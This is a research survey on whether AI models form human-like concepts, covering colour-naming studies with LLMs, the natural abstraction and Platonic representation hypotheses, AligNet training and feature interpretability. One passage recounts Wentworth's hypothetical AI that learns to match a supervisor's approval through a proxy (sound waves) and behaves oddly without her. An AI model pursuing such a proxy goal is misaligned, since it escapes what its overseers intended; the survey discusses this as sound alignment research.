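*Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested whether large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, already know human colour categories. The study gave 39 models the 330 chips as numerical colour codes and asked them to choose an English colour word for each. Many of the models matched English speakers poorly. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, and Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came close to English speakers. Giving the larger models images of the colours instead of codes did not help. All of the models tested are much less capable than current ones.

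The researchers then tested whether models would organize colours efficiently when they couldn't rely on English words. They adapted a 2013 experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, in which people learned made-up colour words from examples and then used them to name all 330 chips. Each person's answers supplied the examples for the next person. The researchers replaced each person with a language model. Its prompt contained a sample of the previous generation's answers, described only as items with certain "features", and its internal settings never changed. Each chain of learners started with words assigned to chips at random.

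Imel and Zaslavsky ran these chains with four models that had done well at naming colours in English. All four made the random vocabularies efficient, mostly within about four generations, and also made them more like those of human languages.

| Model | Complexity of the final systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Covers the range found in human languages |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lower part of the human range |
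| Llama 3.3 70B | Lower part of the human range |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Lower part of the human range |

The three open models ended up with simple systems, much as Carlsson's networks did when they learned without communicating. With 14 made-up words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and most of the models moved to a simple system straight away. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that these models were worse at learning from long prompts. If so, the difference reflects how well a model can learn a complex system from examples, and newer models might well do better.

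Imel and Zaslavsky argue that the models were not just copying their training data and have a human-like bias towards efficient categories. The made-up words rule out simple copying of English names, but a model may recognize colour codes without being told what they are, and it has probably processed a great deal of text that links such codes to colours. In the English test, all the models did poorly when the researchers replaced the familiar codes with CIELAB coordinates, although those match human perception better. Gemini also did poorly with numbers that described circles of different sizes, each with a line at a different angle, but it formed orderly categories when it received pictures of the circles instead. The bias therefore seems to depend on receiving the items in a form the model can already interpret.

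### Why people can look both efficient and inefficient

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about people. They compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They used an algorithm to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

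The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. Agreement in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger.

The models matched people much less well on typicality, or how good an example an item is of its category. The researchers measured how close a model's representation of "robin" was to its representation of "bird", and correlated scores like this with human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT's was 0.38. These figures come from the input layer, where a model has not yet processed the word in context, but the layers that separated the categories best had even lower correlations. The test does not show how the models would answer if asked which bird is more typical.

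Shani and colleagues then scored both the models' clusters and the human categories with this formula, in which lower is better:

*L* = *I*(*X*;*C*) + *β* · (average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster)

The first term again measures complexity, which here means how much knowing an item's cluster *C* tells you about which item *X* it is. If eight items fall into two clusters of four, the complexity is one bit. The second term measures how spread out each cluster is. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories however many clusters the researchers used. The researchers conclude that models compress information more tightly, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

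This formula differs from the information bottleneck in its second term. In the colour studies, a category is good if its name helps a listener recover what the speaker had in mind, and the distances between colours come from human perception. Shani and colleagues had no such outside standard for what a category should convey, so they used the tightness of the clusters in the representation space.

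A human category can score badly on this measure and still be useful. People count chairs as furniture, and sometimes radios, so the category's members may lie far apart in a model's space. But a person who hears "furniture" still learns a good deal about what to expect. The comparison also favours the models' clusters, because the algorithm that made them keeps items close to the centre of their cluster, which the second term rewards, while people didn't form their categories with that aim.

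People can be both near-optimal and inefficient, because the two claims refer to different kinds of efficiency. The choice of subject matter probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Imel and Zaslavsky cite studies that used the information bottleneck and found that personal pronouns and words for household objects in human languages are efficient too.

Shani and colleagues suggest that looser categories help people reason flexibly, but their experiment did not test this. They found that models with tighter clusters scored no better on a broad test of knowledge, so the tightness of a model's clusters is a poor guide to its ability.

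Many possible systems of colour categories are inefficient, such as those that give red and blue one name and orange and turquoise another. But many efficient systems are not used by any known human language, and some of these are more efficient than ours. The efficiency of an AI system's categories is therefore weak evidence that they match human ones, and researchers would have to compare the boundaries directly.

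## Theories that capable learners arrive at the same concepts

The colour studies found many efficient sets of categories that no known human language uses, so efficiency alone doesn't lead every learner to our concepts. Two theories propose that the structure of the world narrows the choice much further. If they are right about people as well as machines, capable AI systems should end up with many human-like concepts even if nobody tries to give them any.

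### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but to predict what the rest of a gearbox will do, you only need to know the gear's angle. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this example to explain the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It makes three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
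- The concepts people use every day are these summaries.
- Many different kinds of learner will find and use roughly the same summaries.

The hypothesis depends on the condition in the first claim, because if fine details usually mattered far away, different learners could keep different ones to suit their needs. Wentworth expects the world to meet this condition mainly because of chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can say where a particular ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so those are the facts worth keeping for anyone making predictions.

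Wentworth thinks the hypothesis, if true, would make alignment much simpler. People care about things like trees and other people, not about arrangements of atoms. Designers could specify those things precisely to an AI that already had the same concepts, although the AI would not necessarily care about them.

Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised objections. One argued that a useful abstraction need not be unique, since cultures and academic fields often divide the same subject differently. Another cited traditional Polynesian sailors, who navigate by tracking the position of a third island, sometimes imaginary, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies. A third commenter expected "trees" to be a more natural concept than "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and evolutionary history.

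Wentworth replied that learners need not all use the same abstractions; people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are distinct, with no near-copies, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will have the same one. That would help explain how people can learn what a word means from a few examples. The reply is more convincing for snow than for justice, and many concepts people would want a safe AI to share, such as harm and fairness, seem closer to justice.

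### What the work on natural latents proves

A latent is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved under what conditions one learner can be sure that its latent is recoverable from another's.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. They make the same predictions about two well-separated portions of the gas, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different latents to explain them. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

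- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning about one portion tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either portion alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You get almost the same reading from either portion, and once you know the temperature, learning how the molecules move in one portion gives you practically no further information about those in the other.

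Under the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition. That condition requires Bob's latent to account for everything that one portion reveals about the other. Either portion reveals the temperature, so Bob's latent must contain it. The guarantee holds only for natural latents because Bob could use a complete description of either portion as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each portion alone.

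The result also holds approximately. If each portion leaves at most *ε* bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition exactly, then his latent leaves at most 2*ε* bits.

The theorem assumes that the learners already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent does not always exist. Even when one latent determines another, calculating the second from the first may be very complicated. For example, if Bob's latent is the position and speed of every molecule in one portion, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never calculate it.

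The theorem also doesn't show that real learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that they often will, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that accounts for the correlations between the observed variables. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of Wentworth's research programme, had already distinguished the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Experiments are still needed to test whether systems do learn similar abstractions.

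### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares trained networks and proposes that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either will recover the same underlying structure.

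"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect capable models to arrive at similar representations. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten, so a model that can do more tasks has fewer possible representations. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

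Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others closest to it in a vision model's representation. They did the same for its caption in a language model's representation, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.2.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Chance would give about 0.01, so the match is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

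Other evidence also suggests that capable models converge. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that matched images to category names using only the internal arrangement of each model's representations, without any paired examples. The method was right 51.1% of the time on a set with ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing.

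### How the evidence has held up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways in which a model's size alone can raise its similarity scores. When there are few test items, measures such as CKA give higher scores by chance to representations with more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data would normally produce.

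The correction removed much of the trend for measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. The correlation between CKA scores and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for nearest-neighbour scores it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

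Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether 1,024 pictures are enough to compare models. In a set that small, two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture because there is no better match. With millions of pictures, a vision model matching a picture of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same car model. The overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

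Some of that fall is inevitable, because ten neighbours are a much smaller share of a larger set. But agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell far less. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the match between vision and language models stayed stable. This suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. More detailed captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words.

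Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued with newer language models. It partly continued when they measured ability with tests close to ordinary text prediction, but the match with vision levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

The newest reply defends a broader kind of convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both the scale of the comparison and the property compared, since their local measure was based on which items are related and their global ones on distances. The paper's own method joins all the items in each representation into a single tree, using the shortest possible total length of links, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction for size, this score also generally rose with model size.

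The tree score may be a weak test of global structure, though, because a tree of this kind always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. This probably helps explain why the tree scores and the nearest-neighbour scores correlated at 0.97. You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 pairs as the original study, so they don't answer the objection about sample size.

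They did confirm that distances converge much less. When they set the scoring so that a 1% mismatch in distance removed about 60% of a shared link's credit, less than 6% of the original score remained. The stricter scoring also flattened the rise in scores with model size, which is better evidence against convergence on distances than the lower scores, because stricter scoring was bound to lower them.

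As of late 2026, the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which more capable vision and language models tend to be more alike in which things they represent as broadly related, at least up to a point. There is little support for the stronger claim that they are approaching one shared representation.

### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

These experiments compared models with each other, and models can converge for reasons that don't apply to people. Many models learn from overlapping internet data, use similar network designs and train on similar objectives, such as predicting missing parts of their input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that representations depend on the test data as well as on the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why their representations are similar.

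In the error studies, image networks shared far more of their mistakes with one another than with people, and they learned some useful patterns that people cannot see. If models are converging on the structure of the world, they may be converging partly on features that people cannot perceive.

Even where machine concepts resemble ours, the models may have learned them from human-made data rather than found them because they are natural. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge a bias among developers, who often set out to imitate human reasoning and so may produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same things.

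A direct test would compare models with people as the models improve. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger models and those trained on several kinds of data should match brain recordings better. Behavioural studies don't show a clear trend of this kind, and in the comparison of 77 language models, size alone made no clear difference.

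### What follows if machines do not find our concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is about natural abstraction. He thinks Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters.

To show why this could be dangerous, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world with quantum field theory, the physics of fundamental particles. The example is a deliberate worst case, and no real computer could run such a model. The AI's predictions are excellent, but its basic terms don't include people, companies or approval.

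Suppose engineers train this AI to do what a supervisor approves of. They can't find the part of its calculations that corresponds to her and tell it to defer to her, so they reward it when its outputs match her verdicts. It might succeed by predicting the sound waves where she sits, which gives the same answers as she does while she is there. When the AI later acts without her, she gives no verdicts, and its behaviour depends on how this substitute for her judgement applies to an empty room. It might favour whatever produces a certain pattern of vibrations in the air.

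Such a capable AI could probably work out what the supervisor would have said, but training rewarded it only for matching verdicts she actually gave, and the stand-in did that perfectly. However, a system trained on human writing gets constant practice at working out what people think, and someone could keep checking its decisions. These are good reasons to doubt that real systems would fail so badly. Real systems also have limited computing power, so they have to summarize the world, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about which summaries they will use.

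The example shows that accurate predictions and good behaviour in training don't determine what an AI's goal refers to. The theorem on natural latents gives limited reassurance, because information can determine something without making it easy to find, as a complete physical description of a gas does with its temperature. Whether alien concepts would give an AI alien motives is a separate question.

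An intermediate view is that as models become more capable, their concepts first become more human-like and then less so. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, attributed this view to Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. By Hubinger's account, weak models have confused concepts, and models closer to human ability have clearer ones that people can recognize. Models that go well beyond human ability may develop concepts that people don't have.

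This conjecture and the natural abstraction hypothesis could both be true. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggested that a superintelligent AI might find equally natural concepts that we still lack. GPT-5.4's relatively poor match with human similarity judgements fits the conjecture, but one model isn't enough to show a trend, and differences in training could also explain the result. If the conjecture is right, we can infer little from a close match between people and today's models about the concepts of systems far more capable than we are.

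## Whether more human-like representations generalize better

Researchers can test whether human-like representations help today's models generalize. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) combined a mathematical argument with a comparison of 491 vision models. They concluded that representations closely matching people's are often sufficient for good generalization, but not necessary.

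### Learning from someone with a different similarity space

Their argument concerns few-shot learning, which is learning a new category from a handful of examples. Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob about an animal that only she can see. They already know the same set of other objects, but each represents those objects differently. Alice can only tell Bob which of two known objects the new animal is closer to, such as a dog rather than a fern. Each comparison gives Bob one bit of information and rules out part of the space where he might place the animal.

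If their representations match perfectly, the number of answers Bob needs grows at least in proportion to *d* log *n*, where *n* is the number of known objects and *d* the number of dimensions in the space. Now suppose that a share *ε* of Alice's comparisons would come out the other way in Bob's representation. For Bob, these answers are like errors on a noisy telephone line. Information theory has a standard formula for how many useful bits each answer then carries:

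*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

Bob needs 1/*C* times as many answers as he would with a perfect match.

| Comparisons on which Alice and Bob differ | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Bob learns quickly when his answers nearly always match Alice's, and also when they are nearly always the reverse of hers, provided he knows this and can reverse them. When they agree 50% of the time, he learns nothing from her answers. If Alice is a person, Bob is a model and labels replace the comparisons, the argument predicts a U-shape, in which models that match people very well or very badly should learn faster from a few examples than models in between.

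Models at the low-alignment end of this curve are odd because they must group things mainly when people keep them apart. A model whose similarities were unrelated to ours would differ from people on about half of all comparisons, which puts it at the bottom of the U.

### The comparison of 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths scored each model against more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They tested how well the models learned the categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 1 to 80 examples per category. They also tested robustness on three sets of unusual images: photographs that most ImageNet models get wrong (ImageNet-A), artistic renditions such as paintings and toys, and black-and-white sketches.

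The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models, chosen by how well their similarities correlated with people's.

| Match with people | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest five | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The order was the same with two other measures of alignment, though the gaps were smaller. The best-matched models were also far better at few-shot learning, however many examples they received.

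Comparing groups of five models from the extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all 491 models, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between accuracy on the unusual images and the square of a model's distance from average alignment ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example when the test pictures resembled those used to measure alignment. It predicted less for pictures of clothing, and less still for handwritten digits.

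It is also unclear whether this is the U-shape that the theory predicts. The theory puts the low point where a model and a person differ on half of their comparisons, but the test measured distance from the average model, which may not be at that point. Model families may also explain some of the pattern, since one family could easily dominate a group of five. All the BEiT models matched people very badly and were good at few-shot learning, while nearly all the MobileNets had a low to medium match and were poor at it.

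BEiT supports the conclusion that a match with people is not necessary. A correlation is not enough to show that a match is sufficient, because the same cause can produce both a good match and good generalization. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that both seemed to improve when a model was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, or when it was trained to imitate another model. If varied training data gives a model human-like similarities and also helps it recognize sketches, well-matched models will do better on sketches even if their similarities contribute nothing. Adjusting for accuracy on ordinary photographs removes only part of this problem, since varied data may help more with sketches.

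Results from other comparisons between existing models conflict on the direction of the relationship. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that vision models that generalize better also match human brain scans better. But *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that one kind of model matched human perception of distorted pictures less well when it was larger, trained for longer or trained on more heavily altered images, all of which usually raise accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements.

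*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that models can pass a standard test of resistance to attacks and still draw category boundaries very unlike people's. The models differed in training method, data and design, so the researchers make no causal claims about why some models' categories were closer to people's.

### Making the same model more human-like

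A better test of cause is to make one model's representations more human-like and compare its performance before and after. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) did this with a linear map fitted to the THINGS odd-one-out choices. The simplest version made the models worse at other tasks. Most THINGS triplets contain three unrelated objects, so people's choices mainly reflect broad categories such as food and animals. A map fitted only to those choices can distort finer distinctions. In one model, only 12% of photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the change.

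The researchers then trained the map both to match human choices and to leave each image's close neighbours in place. This time, 76% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The new map matched human choices almost as well as the simple map, and it improved both few-shot learning and the detection of images that don't belong in a set.

A linear map can only stretch, rotate and shift what a model already represents. To change the model itself, Muttenthaler and colleagues developed AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025. Training a model directly on the THINGS choices doesn't work well, because they cover fewer than two thousand images. As Lampinen and Greff explain, powerful models overfit to such a small set and forget much of what they could do. AligNet gets round this by using a model to produce more judgements:

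1. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text, and fitted a linear map to the THINGS choices without changing the model itself. This "teacher" agreed with 61.7% of human choices, up from 44.2%. They fitted it to estimates of how divided people were on each triplet, as well as to which answer people chose.
2. The teacher sorted more than a million ImageNet photographs into clusters. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each possible answer.
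3. They trained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. A penalty kept each student's internal settings close to their original values.

The student's error on a triplet is the sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*) over the three possible answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability for an answer and *q* is the student's. The error is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student has to learn both that a dog and a fish are clearly more similar to each other than either is to a lorry, and that some triplets have no obvious answer.

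### What changed in the students

The team checked the result with Levels, its dataset of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at different levels of generality. Triplets that test broad distinctions show images from three different categories, those that test fine distinctions show three images from one category, and those that test category boundaries show two images from one category and one from another. At least five people answered each triplet, and a model scored a point when it agreed with the majority.

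| | Broad distinctions | Fine distinctions | Category boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five students before AligNet | 36–57% | 46–63% | 70–90% |
| The same students after AligNet | 66–69% | 60–63% | 93–94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 59% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| Agreement among people | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions. The students had started out very different from one another and ended up nearly equal. They also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

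The Gemini models, which are well behind current ones, did about as well as the better students before AligNet training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than any of those students on broad distinctions. The comparison gives the trained students an advantage, since their training targeted this kind of judgement and used photographs from the same collection as the test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals and found a similar change. Agreement with human triplet choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, and the models became better at predicting activity in a brain region involved in object recognition.

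Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the students had improved at tasks other than judging similarity. In the hardest few-shot test, a simple classifier used the student's representations to learn each category from one labelled picture. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases, across four models and ten sets of images. One model's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

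Another test changed the subtypes within each category. For example, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. All the students improved on all four versions of this test. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, but the ViT-B classifier still got only about 15% of the photographs right.

These tests involve moderate distribution shift and measure only how often a model names a picture correctly. A model that learned from Dalmatians may be tested on poodles, for example, but it is still identifying dogs in photographs. No test requires a system to choose actions, work towards a goal over many steps, or face a case where the best way to score well differs from what people want. The experiment supports the claim that more human-like representations can reduce recognition mistakes, but it gives no direct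 evidence about how a system would act on what it recognizes.

The benefit also seems to be smaller for models that were already good. SigLIP, a strong model of the same type as the teacher, became slightly worse at recognizing degraded images and artistic renditions. For its successor, SigLIP 2, the effect on unusual images was negligible or harmful, though few-shot learning still mostly improved. Model size doesn't explain this, because among three ImageNet classifiers of the same design, the average gain in learning from ten examples grew with size, from 2.4 percentage points for the smallest to 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a leading multimodal model.

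### Human structure or any good set of categories?

AligNet's student models learned from human-like judgements, but also from a strong teacher model and from triplets that put related images together. To separate these influences, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the process with a teacher they had not fitted to human choices.

Students of the ordinary teacher still made most of the gains in learning from one example, and the human-fitted teacher added a small but consistent improvement. The human data mattered much more for agreement with people. ViT-B's score on broad distinctions rose from 36% to 56% with the ordinary teacher and to 68% with the human-fitted one.

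The human data also affected which images within a category the model treated as alike. The researchers picked 200 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same kind of object, for which the similarity scores from the two versions of ViT-B differed most. They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents of each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the version trained on human-like judgements and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which may have relied more on surface differences, such as whether a picture was in colour.

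Few-shot learning results were much worse with random triplets than with triplets that had two images from one cluster. Using ImageNet's own labels instead of clusters worked equally well. Much of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which images belong together, and several sources can supply that information.

Human-like structure may have mattered more in the test with new subtypes. Some students did better than their own teacher on one version of the test, which the researchers take as a sign that the human judgements contributed more there than the teacher did. A network that started from random settings and learned only from AligNet's triplets did nearly as well as the other students on two of the four versions. But it reached only about 27% when it had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories from one example each, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Broad human-like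 structure was enough to sort animals from vehicles, but it couldn't replace ordinary visual training.

If broad categories are what matters, a model might develop human-like representations without training on people's similarity judgments. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by training networks to sort images into very few classes. They took the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction along which the ImageNet photographs differed most. With CLIP, this direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Splitting the images at the midpoint gave two classes, splitting them again along another direction gave four, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch on these classes, using the same design and photographs as for a comparison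 network trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

A simple network that learned only eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-category network and every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a newer model that learned without labels. The comparison did not include AligNet's models. The eight-class network's advantage over the 1,000-category network held for 82% of the objects in THINGS. Even networks that learned broad classes from 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, matched human judgements better than a 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

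A plausible reason is that putting dogs and fish in one broad class encourages a network to represent what they share, which separate labels do not. But coarse classes don't always help. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels, which reflect features such as brightness, matched recordings from high-level visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.

Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These also gave a better match with human judgements than 1,000 categories did. So did sets of at least ten classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of English nouns.

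People influenced all of these classes. They wrote the captions that CLIP learned from, chose the handmade distinctions and compiled WordNet. Classes based on DINOv3 provide the best evidence that people need not supply the categories. These also produced a better match than the 1,000 categories when there were at least eight classes, although people still took and selected the photographs.

Mehta and Bonner show that a few broad categories can produce human-like similarities, but they did not test whether their networks learn new categories faster or cope better with unusual images. AligNet shows that adding human-like similarities to a good teacher modestly improves accuracy. Neither study compares human categories with a non-human set that is equally well organized. The tests also favour human categories, because the correct answers are labels that people chose. A model that sorted animals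 accurately into its own groups could still do badly at learning "dog" from one picture.

### Where a closer match costs accuracy

Some attempts to make models more human-like have lowered their performance. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained student models directly on the THINGS choices, accuracy in learning ImageNet categories from one example fell below the original level in almost every case. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trained multimodal language models to follow the dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices and reported a slight loss on general tasks.

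Training on brain recordings can also reduce a model's accuracy on its own task. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task &amp; Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), this training raised a small vision model's match with the recordings from 0.529 to 0.535, while its task accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but four other models changed in the same direction.

Whether more human-like representations make a model worse at a task probably depends on how much detail the task requires. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes earlier work in which models adjusted to human judgements of image similarity became better at counting objects, outlining them and finding other pictures of the same item. Finding similar pictures should be easier when the model's measure of similarity matches people's. A model that has to tell apart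 two hundred species of bird needs distinctions that most people overlook, and training on broad human judgements can blur these distinctions unless something preserves them. Mehta and Bonner likewise accept that fine-grained recognition requires a model to learn much more than a few broad classes.

People's judgements are also flawed and inconsistent, which is one reason Muttenthaler and colleagues think a perfect match may not always be desirable in a technical system. For some problems, human representations are of little use. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples, and argue that a model for such work should match the physical laws governing the molecules instead of how people think about them.

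## Whether people can understand what a model has represented

A model for protein folding may work best with concepts that people lack, but its users could then struggle to tell what it is responding to. Those who favour human-like concepts argue that such concepts avoid this problem. If a model groups things as people do, researchers should be able to find the internal activity that represents dogs, name it and check that the name fits.

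In this work, a feature is a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a two-part test of whether a feature represents a human concept. The feature has to activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and changing the feature has to change the corresponding part of the output. For example, a "dog" feature should activate in response to dogs, and suppressing that feature should make the model worse at recognizing them.

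Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this may fail when the model's concept doesn't match a human one. For example, VGG-16's "animal" dimension also covered cages and wire mesh.

### Reading the features of six vision models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understand the features of six vision models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

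A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For ViT-B, it replaced the 768 numbers describing each image patch with at most 38 active features out of a possible 7,680.

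The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 categories and chose for the test the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activated it strongly and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one experiment, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

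Earlier studies had asked people which of two new images would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could partly answer by elimination. With ResNet-50, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the example images gave almost no information about the feature.

The clicking task avoids this problem by comparing the feature's activity at the clicked point with its activity elsewhere in the image. Let *p* be the share of the image where activity is no higher than at the click, and *m* the share where it is no higher than average. The score is

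- 0.5 · *p*/*m* if the click is below average
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

If *m* is 0.6, a click with a *p* of 0.8 scores 0.75. A click at a point of average activity always scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the picture.

The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured by a version of CLIP. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median scores, with the clicking score out of 100.

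| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
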